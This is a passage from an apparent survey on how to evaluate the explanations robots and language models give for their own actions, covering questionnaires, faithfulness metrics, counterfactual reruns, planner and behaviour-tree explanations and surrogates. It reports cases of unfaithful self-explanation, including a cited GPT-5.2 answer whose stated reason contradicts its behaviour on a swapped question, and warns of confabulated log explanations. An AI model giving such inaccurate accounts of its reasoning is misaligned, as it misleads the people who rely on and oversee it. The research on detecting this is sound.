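Holzinger, Carrington and Müller introduced a rival instrument, the System Causability Scale, in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019). It has ten statements, each with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *APOLLO* (2024), which used the scale to test warnings about phishing emails, adds up the ten answers, divides by 50, and describes the result as lying between 0 and 1. If the answers count from 1 to 5, however, the lowest possible score is 0.2, and a score of 0.6, which looks like a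 modest success, is what a person who is neutral about every statement would produce.

The scale's developers also mention that adding up the answers assumes the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" is as large as the next one, when only the order of the answers is known. Translation can change the scale too. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes an Italian version with nine statements instead of ten, because expert reviewers rated one too low to keep. Nine answers can total at most 45, so dividing by 50 would cap the Italian score at 0.9.

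The generator that always names the person as the cause would probably score well on two of the scale's ten statements. A visitor who saw the robot meet somebody and retreat would probably agree with "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". The generator would also earn full marks on "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations", because it writes the same sentence 20 times. A faithful generator might score lower on that statement, because it names the person on Monday and the battery on Tuesday in what looks like the same situation.

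The longest of these questionnaires comes from Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, who say that researchers without a standard metric fall back on intuition or ad hoc methods. They tested 30 questions on 286 participants. The questions cover transparency ("I understand why the agent used specific information in its explanation"), usability and simulatability, and the results correlated with measures of trust and performance. Simulatability normally means how well a person can predict what the system will do. Here participants rate statements like "I would not understand how to apply the explanations to new questions", so the questionnaire measures how well they think they can predict it.

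Wachowiak and colleagues also point out that researchers wrote many such questionnaires for software without a body, such as programs that classify medical images or decide on loans. Unlike that software, a robot has to get a person's attention politely and can point at things. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) describes the development of a scale made for robots. Its first experiment used eight picture stories in which the robot's behaviour was high or low in explainability, legibility and predictability, to test whether people's ratings changed accordingly. A scale worded for robots still relies on people's own judgement of what they understand, though. *SHRIMP* (2026) lists items from the Transparency of Robots Scale, including "I cannot explain the robot's behavior." A visitor who has just read about the person in the corridor would disagree with that item in all 20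 cases, and would be mistaken in 8.

### Similarity to human-written texts

Researchers can also collect human-written explanations once and then have a program compute how closely a generator's texts match them. Wachowiak and colleagues note that this is fast and lets researchers compare many generators on the same reference texts, but that such collections are rare and expensive to make. Ehsan and colleagues trained an agent directly on reasons people gave for moves in the video game Frogger, without making this comparison.

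The score depends on who wrote the references. Bystanders who watched the 20 retreats would have written about the person nearly every time, and the false generator would match them almost perfectly. A generator that correctly mentioned the battery in 8 cases would lose points for it. References by engineers who had traced each root cause would reverse the ranking. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that people explain the same decision in different ways, so a single reference text causes other valid explanations to be counted as errors. They also want to know who the raters are, because technical language may convince a layperson even when a specialist spots flawed reasoning in it.

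### Effects on the user

A robot's explanation is meant to change how well people and the robot work together, what people think of the robot, or what they understand about it. Team performance is the easiest of these to measure, for example by time taken or errors avoided. An explanation can improve one of these measures while worsening the other, since a person who reads it before approving a decision works more slowly but may prevent more mistakes.

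Better performance doesn't show that an explanation is true either. Suppose the operator of the delivery robot reads the 20 explanations and moves deliveries to hours when the corridor is empty. This prevents the 12 retreats caused by people but not the 8 caused by the battery, so failed deliveries fall by 60%. The operator will reasonably credit the explanations, even though 8 of them were false.

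To measure trust, Hoffman and colleagues offer eight statements covering topics such as the user's confidence and wariness and the system's predictability and reliability. Researchers have to reword them for robots. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that an explanation should sometimes lower trust, for example when it reveals that a robot made the right decision for the wrong reason. They also cite a literature review which found that people start with low trust in robots and gain it with experience, while trust in virtual AI tends to start high and fall. A researcher who measures trust before and after a session with a talking robot therefore needs a second group whose robot stays silent, because trust may rise through familiarity alone.

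*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* (2025) argues that ratings of confidence or understanding reveal users' opinions, and that researchers should observe what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent's behaviour. Simulation tests do this. In forward simulation, a person sees a new situation and predicts what the system will do. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it, the person sees the input, the output and the explanation, and works out what would have to change for the system to produce the correct output.

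A visitor who believes a false rule about a robot may still predict its behavior correctly whenever somebody blocks its way. If every test situation is like this, the visitor will appear to understand the robot perfectly. The tester can expose the false rule by asking what the robot would do with a full battery and nobody in its way.

### Thirty properties and few shared instruments

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024), a systematic review, narrowed 3,103 search results to 73 papers reporting 77 user studies and found 30 properties that researchers had measured. Eleven concern how users experience the explanation, such as whether it seems understandable or sufficient. Seventeen concern the interaction with the system, and two concern performance. The studies most often measured trust in the system (46 of the 77), followed by understanding of the system (31),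 satisfaction with the explanation (22) and performance on the task (20). The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", which probably raised the first two counts.

The reviewers excluded robots and chatbots that explain their own actions, so these numbers come from neighbouring fields. They also left out faithfulness because they class it as a quality that developers check without users. Their 30 properties include "correct", but only in the sense that the explanation seems correct to the user.

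Only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used. Four studies used Hoffman's satisfaction scale, and the reviewers report that none kept its original form, which they describe as nine items with three possible answers. But that was the form specialists used to judge the candidate statements, before the team dropped one. Two of the four studies used eight items and five answers, so they may have been closer to the finished scale than the reviewers thought. Another used five items and seven answers, and the fourth did not specify. If one laboratory finds that explanations increase trust and another finds no effect, readers often cannot tell whether the difference comes from the users or only from the questionnaires.

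### Timing and need

A good explanation is a nuisance if it comes at the wrong moment. Wachowiak and colleagues consider timing more critical for robots than for most software. Someone checking an image classifier can press a button when an explanation would help, but someone assembling furniture with a robot may be too busy to ask, unable to ask because of a disability, or working with a robot that doesn't understand speech. The robot then has to decide when to speak.

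Researchers can interrupt a task at various points and ask people what they know about the situation, a method borrowed from research on situation awareness. They can also ask people to think aloud, but this may change how people behave if they do it during the task, and may not reproduce what they really thought if they do it afterwards over a recording. In a study by Wachowiak and colleagues, people watched recordings of themselves playing a cooperative cooking game and described their thoughts, and two annotators marked the moments of confusion or error when an explanation would have helped.

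Liquin and Lombrozo looked for signs that an explanation is needed. They showed people "why" questions from Reddit, asked how strongly each demanded an answer, and tested 13 possible predictors. Expected usefulness was a strong predictor, and so was whether answering took expertise. By either standard, the robot's retreat in the corridor calls for an explanation, and the best time to give it is probably as the robot turns. The false generator can produce an explanation by then as easily as a faithful one can.

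### Why users cannot certify faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that asking users cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Users who need an explanation don't know that reasoning well enough to check the explanation against it, so they can judge only its plausibility, or whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg reject comparison with human-provided correct answers for the same reason. Those answers reflect what people think the model *should* do, but an explanation must also be faithful when the model is wrong.

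They also reject users' success at a task as a measure, using the example of a fictional system that highlights words in a text to show what its decision depended on. It highlights random meaningful words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the decisions with sensible-looking highlights and perform better, but the highlights tell them nothing about how the system decides. A robot could do the same by writing fluent sentences when it can locate itself and garbled ones when it is lost. The operator would step in at the right moments even if every sentence were untrue.

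The argument against user ratings seems right, but it applies with less force to people who can inspect the controller. A visitor needs the delivery robot's explanation, while an engineer can compare that explanation with the behaviour tree and the log instead of relying on what sounds convincing. The engineer doesn't have this advantage with a learned policy. Wachowiak and colleagues likewise regard faithfulness as less of a problem for planners, because an explanation can use the same symbols as the planner. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want somebody to check, since they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified.

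### Consistency and sufficiency

One answer is to leave people out and compare explanations with decisions statistically. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, do this with two conditional probabilities. They work with classifiers, systems that assign a label to each input, but the notation carries over to a robot that chooses between turning back and driving on:

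- x is one situation, meaning everything the system takes in at that moment.
- f(x) is the system's decision in that situation.
- e(x) is the explanation it gives.
- μ is the distribution of situations, or how often each kind comes up in practice.
- x′ is another situation drawn at random from μ.
- A(x′, e(x)) means that the reason given in e(x) also holds in x′, even if the system gave a different explanation there.

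Consistency is the probability that two situations with the same explanation also have the same decision:

m_c(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x) )

Sufficiency is the probability that the decision is the same wherever the stated reason holds:

m_s(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x) | A(x′, e(x)) )

Averaging consistency or sufficiency over all situations, weighted by μ, gives a score for the whole system. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two measures with a program that labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. To measure consistency, a tester looks at the other photographs that received the explanation "contains a zebra". To measure sufficiency, the tester looks at every photograph with a zebra in it, including one whose label the program explained by a baobab tree.

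The delivery robot's false generator gets a perfect consistency score, a probability of 1, because all 20 cases have the same sentence and the same decision. Its sufficiency can be lower. Suppose that on 30 other occasions that month the robot had enough charge and drove past a person standing aside. "A person in the corridor" is then true of 50 situations, and the robot turned back in 20 of them, so the sufficiency is 0.4. But a tester who has only the records of the 20 retreats, perhaps because the robot explains itself only when something goes wrong, will calculate a sufficiency of 1.

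This illustrates the dependence on μ that Dasgupta and colleagues stress. For an animal recogniser, an explanation that ignores marsupials may be fine in North America but poor in Australia. Similarly, an operator who moves the robot to a busier building would have to measure explanation quality again.

The two measures are harder to apply to free text, because the same explanation may never occur twice. *DISCRET* (2024), which applies them to predictions about the effects of treatments, gives the formula for estimating consistency from a sample. For each case, the formula calculates what share of the other cases with the same explanation also have the same decision. A case whose explanation occurs only once contributes zero. A language model that words every explanation differently could therefore be right 20 times out of 20 and still score zero, unless someone first groups its sentences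 by meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can verify the faithfulness of explanations from samples without some repetition among them. Measuring sufficiency also requires a reason definite enough to check in other situations, such as "my battery was below 20%" rather than "conditions were unfavourable".

### Predicting what a language model will do

Researchers who study language models have developed a test that accepts free text as it is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and predicts what the first model will say about a patient who differs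 in one or two features. It predicts once with the explanation and once without. If A_with and A_without are its shares of correct predictions, then the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they lowered accuracy.

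Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five predictors. The gain was positive for every model and ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, a car had to hit either four men or four women. GPT-5.2 let the car continue into the men and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it had the car swerve into the men.

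Neither this study nor the related *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested a robot. The "robot" whose answers Hong and Roth's participants predicted was a language model answering yes-or-no questions.

The most serious objection comes from a control experiment by Mayne and colleagues. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They take this drop, which appears in all five families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, the substituted explanations still produced between 88% and 95% of the original gain (calculated from the paper's figures), although the models that wrote them had no access to the process they were explaining.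 Models with similar training may well use similar criteria, in which case a substituted explanation can be accurate. Even so, a high gain alone is weak evidence of where an explanation came from.

The result also depends on the predictor and the test questions. Hong and Roth found that post-hoc explanations, written after the answer, raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 32 percentage points. A stronger predictor, which had less room to improve, gained about 16. The gains also varied with how the questions were altered, and the best method for one predictor was not always the best for the other.

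Herrewijnen and colleagues object more broadly to tests that alter a language model's input and observe the output. The same input can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also ignore the altered text and answer from what it learned in training, or react to some artificial pattern in the alteration. Mayne and colleagues address some of these problems by taking their altered cases from real datasets and estimating how much random variation lowers the measured gain. Because Qwen3-32B's answers vary, even a perfect predictor could have reached a gain of only 77.8% for that model. The measured gain was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall had other causes. They concede that their metric, as an average, may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

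### Removing the person and running it again

The delivery robot allows a more direct test because its engineers can change the supposed cause. They load each of the 20 cases into a simulator with the recorded battery level, map and starting position, remove the person, and run the controller. If the person caused the retreat, the robot should drive on. As a cross-check, they put the person back and raise the battery to 50%.

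| | 12 cases, person blocking | 8 cases, battery low |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot did | Turned back | Turned back |
| Cause in the generator's text | Person | Person |
| Rerun without the person | Drives on | Turns back |
| Rerun with the person, battery at 50% | Turns back | Drives on |
| Does the text name the cause? | Yes | No |

The 8 false explanations can be identified immediately, without human ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend assessing faithfulness separately for different kinds of input. Doing so here shows that the generator, which is right 60% of the time overall, is right every time a person blocks the way and wrong every time the battery is low. An engineer who knows this can give the generator access to the battery reading.

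When engineers rerun the case without the person, the robot gets farther along the corridor, where its battery may drop below 20% and send it home anyway. The engineers should therefore count only retreats at the original place and time. If the controller includes a learned policy or noisy sensors, each case needs more than one rerun. If the robot turns back in 9 of 10 runs with the person and 3 of 10 without, the person's presence made the retreat more likely but did not guarantee it, and an explanation would have to include that.

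The cause is harder to identify when a person blocks the way for 30 seconds *and* the battery is at 19%. If the engineers remove the person, the robot still turns back because of the battery. If they charge the battery instead, it still turns back because of the person. Each test alone seems to show that the factor it changed didn't matter, and the robot drives on only when the engineers change both. The reruns show that either condition would have been enough to make the robot turn back, but not which one did. The engineers need the behaviour tree's record to see that the tree checked the battery first and never reached the rule about people.

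## Explanations derived from the robot's planner or decision model

Engineers can use the behaviour tree's record to see whether the person or the battery made the delivery robot turn back, and the same record can supply the content of the robot's explanation. A program reads the tree, plan or learned values that selected the action, works out a reason from them and puts it into a template. The explanation is therefore based on what selected the action, but the program can still introduce errors when it works out the reason or puts it into words, and the step most prone to error differs between methods.

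### From a failed condition to a sentence

In 2021, Han and colleagues published algorithms that answer questions about a behaviour tree while it runs. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes how they work. To answer "What are you doing?", the robot names the node that is running. To answer "Why are you doing this?", it names a node higher in the tree, so a robot driving along a corridor might say "To deliver the parcel." It can also describe the whole tree as its goal. These answers come directly from the tree, but they cannot explain why the robot did not do something.

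Love and colleagues' own method covers that question. They illustrate it with a five-node tree, which also fits the delivery robot's battery rule (without the part that keeps the robot at the dock until it is fully charged):

- Fallback (the root)
  - Sequence
    - Condition: is the battery above 20%?
    - Action: deliver the parcel
  - Action: drive to the dock

A fallback node ticks its children from left to right and moves on to the next only when one fails. With the battery at 19%, the condition fails, so the sequence fails without ticking the delivery, and the fallback moves on to "drive to the dock".

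To explain the robot's behavior, a program first turns its behavior tree into a causal model. Each node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned, and an action node gets a third for what it decided. The links between these variables follow from the tree's tick rules, which determine when each node runs. For example, the delivery action runs only if the battery check returned success. Developers specify which measurements each condition and action reads or changes, and how those measurements affect one another. During operation, the robot records every change to these variables.

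When someone asks, "Why didn't you go on with the delivery?", the program loads the stored values, changes the variables upstream of the delivery one at a time, and recomputes the rest each time.

| Change tried | Battery check returns | Does the delivery run? |
|---|---|---|
| Root does not run | Nothing | No |
| Sequence does not run | Nothing | No |
| Battery check does not run | Nothing | No |
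| Battery check forced to succeed | Success | Yes |
| Battery reading raised to 50% | Success | Yes |

Either of two changes would have let the delivery run, so the program has found two reasons. A template can turn the more useful reason into "I did not go on with the delivery because my battery reading was 19%. If it had been 50%, I would have gone on." When no single change is enough, the program tries pairs of changes, then larger groups, up to a set limit.

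The person in the corridor can't appear in this explanation, because no node in the tree checks whether anybody is there. A generator that works from camera images has no such safeguard. However, if the developers forget to list a measurement that a node reads, the search will never identify it as a cause. The search also tries only sample values of a continuous quantity such as charge. If the samples are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, no answer will mention the 20% threshold.

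The wording of an explanation can also mislead. For example, a second condition, "is the corridor clear?", could come between the battery check and the delivery. If a person blocks the corridor while the battery is at 19%, the battery check fails and the corridor check never runs. Neither charging the battery nor removing the person would have saved the delivery on its own. But under Love and colleagues' rules, the delivery depends directly only on the node to its left. The search can therefore change the corridor check from "invalid", the label for a node that has not run, to "success", and the delivery goes ahead. The search then stops because it has found a reason with a single change. A careless template would express this as "I turned back because the corridor check did not succeed", and any visitor would think this referred to the person. The method does allow follow-up questions, and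 "Why did the corridor check not run?" leads to the battery.

Love and colleagues tested whether the method could find a cause they had planted. They ran a tree from a default starting state, changed one variable, ran it again and found the first point at which the two runs differed. They then had the program explain the difference and checked whether the changed variable was among the reasons it gave. They made 1,800 comparisons using 450 random combinations of trees and environments. The change did not affect the robot's behaviour in 1,113 of these comparisons. In the other 687, the program found the planted cause every time, taking at most 0.37 seconds.

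A repeat of the test used a simulated robot that runs a memory exercise, showing a user a sequence of symbols and asking the user to repeat it. The robot's tree has 33 nodes and its environment has 26 variables. The change altered the behaviour in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the program again found the cause every time, in at most 1.3 seconds. Two language models given the same information found the cause in at most 53% of runs, although they were fairly small and worked from a single prompt.

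The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search should always succeed unless the program has a bug. The two runs differ because of one variable, and the search tries changing that variable back in a model that follows the simulation's own rules. The test did not check whether a model that engineers write for a physical robot would match that robot. Love and colleagues name a related problem as probably their biggest limitation. The method assumes that the same state always leads to the same result, whereas real sensors are noisy and real wheels slip.

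### Planning again with the user's alternative

A planner works from a model of the task, which contains the objects, the starting state, the goal, and the conditions, effects and duration of each action. The easiest way to explain its output is to restate it in sentences. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this for an underwater vehicle that inspects offshore structures. One line of the vehicle's plan contains the action "navigation", the points wp0 and wp10, a starting time of 0 and a duration of 10. From this the system produces "auv has started moving from wp0 to wp10", followed by the start time and duration. Once the vehicle's software marks the action as achieved, the system adds that the vehicle is now at wp10, which will be wrong if the vehicle has misjudged its position. When an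 action fails, the system receives the type of fault, such as hardware or battery, and a level of risk, and presents the new plan.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that a plan lays out the means to a goal but not the reasons for choosing them. They showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", six with "what" and five with "how". They sorted 151 of the 168 (90%) into seven contrastive types. In the most common type, with 75 questions, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. "Why did you turn back?" would presumably be a question of this type.

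To answer a contrastive question, Krarup and colleagues turn the user's suggestion into a constraint, add it to the planning model and run the same planner again. Any plan that satisfies the restricted model is also valid in the original one, so the new plan can be compared directly with the original plan. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) defines the comparison as the actions kept, removed and added, along with the difference in cost.

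Their worked example is a warehouse with two robots, Tom and Jerry. Pallet 1 must go to shelf 6 and pallet 2 to shelf 1, and a robot must prepare each shelf before anyone can unload there. A plan's cost is the number of minutes it takes. In the original plan, Jerry delivers both pallets, pallet 1 first, while Tom prepares the shelves.

| Constraint from the user's question | New plan | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
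| None | Jerry delivers both pallets | 20.003 |
| Jerry may unload pallet 1 only after unloading pallet 2 | Tom delivers pallet 1 | 27.503 |
| Jerry may unload pallet 2 only between minutes 11 and 13 | Tom delivers pallet 2 | 23.502 |
| Jerry must unload pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13 | None exists | – |
| Tom must prepare shelf 1 at least 8 minutes later | Jerry has to wait for Tom to move away | 27.501 |

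The figures 23.502 and 27.501 are the finishing times of the printed plans. A template could use the first two rows to produce "Unloading pallet 2 first would have taken 27.5 minutes instead of 20." The last row shows why Tom seems to prepare the shelf far too early. If he prepared it later, he would be in Jerry's way and the job would take 7.5 minutes longer.

Translating the question into a constraint is a weak point. A manager who asks why pallet 1 came first probably doesn't care which robot carries what. But the constraint in the second row names Jerry, and the answer is a delay of 7.5 minutes. The plan in the third row, which the planner found for a different question, also delivers pallet 2 first and takes only 3.5 minutes longer than the original. It breaks the constraint in the second row only because Tom delivers pallet 2. The 7.5-minute answer is therefore exact for the constraint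 but more than double the right answer to the manager's question.

Users also have to phrase their questions in the planner's vocabulary. That vocabulary has no term for a pallet taking "too long" between two shelves, for instance, but a user can express this by adding several constraints in turn. The planner may also include the user's preferred action without using it, for example by sending a robot somewhere and straight back. Krarup and colleagues leave fixing this second problem to future work.

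Even when the alternative plan is worse, that may not be why the planner didn't choose it. If the planner always finds the best plan, it rejected the alternative for being worse, and the explanation is faithful. But planners often return a valid plan that isn't the best, because finding the best would take too long. Such a planner may never have evaluated the alternative, and the 7.5 minutes would then be a sound justification worked out afterwards. Krarup and colleagues say that their explanations can't answer questions about the planning process itself. Sometimes the second plan turns out to be better than the first, so the robot can't justify its choice and the user has found an improvement.

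### Telling users only what they are missing

If a user finds a robot's plan odd because they believe something different about the task, the robot only needs to correct that belief, not produce a second plan. Krarup and colleagues call this model reconciliation and trace it to work by Chakraborti and colleagues in 2017. Sakai and Nagai's formal definition of an explanation describes the same idea in general terms.

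For example, a delivery robot might use the lift to reach room 214 in 90 seconds, although the ramp would take only 60. The robot's model contains three facts that the user's lacks: the ramp is closed, the lobby lights are off and room 210 has a new occupant. A program can add each fact separately to a copy of the user's model and plan again. With the lights or the new occupant added, the plan still uses the ramp. With the closed ramp added, the plan uses the lift, so the robot says only "The ramp is closed". If no single fact is enough, the program tries combinations, as the search through the behaviour tree does.

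The resulting explanation is short and contains only facts from the robot's own model, but the robot needs a model of the user to choose which facts to include. Krarup and colleagues note that the earlier work assumed the planner knows or learns this user model. They don't make that assumption, so their users have to ask questions. If a robot guesses wrongly about what a visitor knows, its explanation may be faithful and correct without helping the visitor.

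Reconciliation may also choose a fact that persuades the user but played no part in the robot's decision. In the earlier case with both a blocked corridor and a low battery, telling a visitor either of the robot's two rules would lead them to expect a retreat. Reconciliation can therefore pick the rule about people, even though the tree never reached it. To explain the decision faithfully, the program needs the record of what ran as well as the difference between the two models.

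### The chance of reaching the goal

A robot trained by reinforcement learning may have no conditions or plan to report. It tries actions, collects rewards and keeps a Q-value for each action in each state. A Q-value estimates the reward still to come, with the reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9, for each further step it takes to reach. The explanation "I went left because the Q-value was 0.744" is faithful but means nothing to most people.

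In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) explain a robot's actions using its probability of completing the task instead of the Q-value, and they estimate that probability in three ways. For example, a robot might say that it went right because doing so gave it a 95.8% chance of reaching the table.

The simplest is to count. If the robot has taken action *a* in state *s* a total of T_t times, and T_s of these were in attempts that reached the goal, then

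P(s, a) = T_s / T_t

This method requires storing whole attempts, which soon becomes impractical. It also gives early failures as much weight as recent attempts, so a robot that fails 100 times and then succeeds 100 times has an estimated success probability of 50%, even if it now succeeds every time.

Alternatively, the robot can learn the probabilities in a separate table while it learns its Q-values. After each step it applies

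P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α is the learning rate, and φ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The updates gradually pass credit for completing the task back to the steps that led to it.

The cheapest estimate comes directly from the Q-value. If R is the reward for completing the task and the robot is n discounted steps from it, then Q is roughly R × γⁿ. Cruz and colleagues convert this into

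P̂(s, a) = (1 − σ) × (½ × log₁₀(Q(s, a) / R) + 1)

and cut the result off at 0 and 1. The parameter σ stands for how often an action has an unintended result.

They tested the estimates in a simulated building with six rooms, training 20 agents over 300 attempts. Two routes of equal length lead from the first room to the goal, and each room along the way has an exit that ends the attempt. They judged the estimates against the counted probabilities and included a deliberately noisy copy of those probabilities for comparison.

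| Mean squared error against the counts | Actions work as intended | 10% of actions are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate table | 0.0110–0.0178 | 0.0153–0.0171 |
| Formula from Q-values | 0.0065–0.0095 | 0.0045–0.0068 |
| Noisy copy | 0.0187–0.0245 | 0.0166–0.0271 |

The ranges cover the three actions available in the first room. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 7 to 10 percentage points for the formula and 10 to 13 for the table. For one action in the uncertain building, the table was slightly farther from the counts than the noisy copy (0.0171 against 0.0166). Errors of this size matter because the explanations depend on small differences. After 50 attempts, for example, the counted chances were 70% for going right and 64% for staying put.

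The formula does well here partly because the building is so small. Its estimate of the chance of success falls with distance from the reward, even when there is no risk of failure. With γ at 0.9, each extra step takes off about 2.3 percentage points, so a robot that never fails but is 20 discounted steps from its reward would report a 54% chance of success. From 44 steps away, it would report 0%. It is also unclear where the 95.8% in the example above comes from, since Cruz and colleagues pair it with a Q-value of 0.744, for which their formula gives 93.6%.

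They also used the formula for a simulated robot arm that uses a camera to sort six objects. The robot could then say that grabbing an object had a 59% chance of success and moving left had a 38% chance. The team had no counts to compare these percentages with in this task.

An explanation can give an accurate probability of success and still be wrong about why the robot acted. The robot chooses actions by their Q-values, and Cruz and colleagues say that the separate probability table exists only for explanation, so the two can rank actions differently. If a delivery robot also earns rewards for speed, it may prefer a quick route with a 90% chance of success to a slow one with 95%. "I took this route because it is the most likely to succeed" would then be false, even if the table were accurate. The formula always ranks actions in the same order as the Q-values, so it reflects the robot's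 preferences, but its output is not really a probability. In the six-room test, the agents also chose actions partly at random, with better-rated ones more likely, so a robot would occasionally pick an action that was not its highest-rated.

Even an accurate probability of success doesn't explain why success is likely, so the person who asked about the corridor learns nothing about the battery, the obstacle or the closed ramp. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) contrasts such goal-driven explanations with state-based ones, which name features that the robot perceived. The percentage also doesn't show how the robot arrived at it. In one version of the building, the robots at first favoured the right-hand route, and in another the left-hand one. The routes were equivalent, and Cruz and colleagues attributed the preference for the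 left to the robots happening to explore that way first. Saying that the left had a better chance was therefore misleading about the building, because the difference came from the robots' experience.

### Explaining a simpler model in the controller's place

For a large learned policy, developers may fit a surrogate model, such as a small decision tree, to the policy's recorded inputs and actions, and then explain the surrogate instead of the policy. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* takes this approach for robots that inspect pipelines or explore under water, where operators can't supervise directly and communication is limited. It reports that the surrogates approximated the robots' autonomy satisfactorily, and it uses them to generate causal, contrastive and counterfactual explanations.

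How well a surrogate imitates a controller is its fidelity, or rate of agreement:

fidelity = situations in which both choose the same action / all situations compared

A surrogate model can have high fidelity and still give useless explanations. If a robot turns back in 50 of 1,000 situations, a surrogate that always predicts "drive on" has a fidelity of 95%, but it is wrong every time the robot turns back. Calculating fidelity separately for each action reveals this failure.

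That remedy doesn't help when the surrogate has picked up the wrong cause. Suppose the delivery robot's old battery always falls below 20% by five in the afternoon. Engineers collect 200 situations, 160 from before five, in which the robot drove on, and 40 from after five, in which it turned back. They fit a decision tree to these and get the rule "turn back after 17:00". Its fidelity is 100%, both for turning back and for driving on. A program that reads this tree correctly produces "I turned back because it was after five o'clock. At four, I would have gone on."

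This text describes the surrogate accurately but misdescribes the robot, which has no rule about the time. After the engineers fit a new battery, the robot keeps driving in the evening too. In another 200 situations with the same mix of times, the surrogate still predicts 40 retreats, but the robot makes none, so the surrogate's fidelity drops to 80%. The engineers could not have found the mistake from the original 200 situations, because the battery was low in all the evening situations and in no others. Rerunning one evening situation on the real controller with a charged battery would have exposed it.

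Love and colleagues make the same criticism of surrogates in general. Without an explicit model of causes, a surrogate may identify a merely correlated variable as the cause, or generate a counterfactual situation that could never occur. They also mention projects that fit behaviour trees as surrogates for less readable controllers. An explanation taken from a behaviour tree is therefore faithful to the robot only if that tree controls it.

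### Where the model stops, and what gets cut

All these methods can cite only causes represented in the structure they read. The behaviour tree can show that the robot stopped because the action "drive to the dock" failed. But if that action failed because the costmap still marked an open doorway as blocked, the robot can't mention the costmap unless somebody has included it in the model. If a learned detector put the obstacle there, the explanation may go back no further than the detector's output. Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues conclude from their review that explanation systems don't yet cover the full complexity of a robot's behaviour. A program that works from one part of the controller should at least be able to say "I don't have a record of that", because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a cause didn't exist or just wasn't recorded.

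Within those limits, a program may still produce too many explanations. For the memory exercise, Love and colleagues' program gave an average of 9.7 explanations per question and as many as 37. Some referred to internal details, such as whether a particular node had run. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the list to keep only the most relevant or most plausible reasons, or summarising it with a language model. Templates could be used for the wording instead, and one user study they cite found templates easier to understand than generated text.

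Shortening an explanation is safe if each reason would have been enough to change the outcome by itself, but not if the reasons work only together. "My battery was at 19%" can stand in for "the battery check failed", and the visitor loses little. One of Love and colleagues' examples, however, has a variable that is true only when two others are true, and both of those are false. For the delivery robot, this might be a route that is usable only if the fire door is open and the lift is working, when neither is the case. The full explanation is "I did not take this route because the door was shut and the lift was out of order. If the door had been open *and* the lift working, I would have taken it." The shorter "because the door was shut" still gives a true reason that the controller used, but if somebody opens the door, the robot still won't take the route.

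## Explanations written by language models from robot records

With templates, a programmer has to decide in advance which reasons a robot can give. A language model needs only a text record and can answer questions nobody foresaw, so since 2023 several teams have given their robots' logs to language models. But a model may also answer when the record doesn't contain the answer. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer*, warn that a model without the relevant logs may confabulate, writing sentences that are statistically likely but unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

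### From the log to the sentence

Suppose the delivery robot's log includes these five messages, among many others, from around the time it turned back:

| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| 14:01:08 | Battery 20.2% |
| 14:02:05 | Person detected 1.8 m ahead |
| 14:02:07 | Battery 19% |
| 14:02:07 | Delivery cancelled |
| 14:02:08 | New goal: dock |

A careful reader would suspect the battery, because the delivery ended in the same second as the 19% reading. But none of the five messages records the battery as the cause, and some of them may never reach the language model that answers the visitor.

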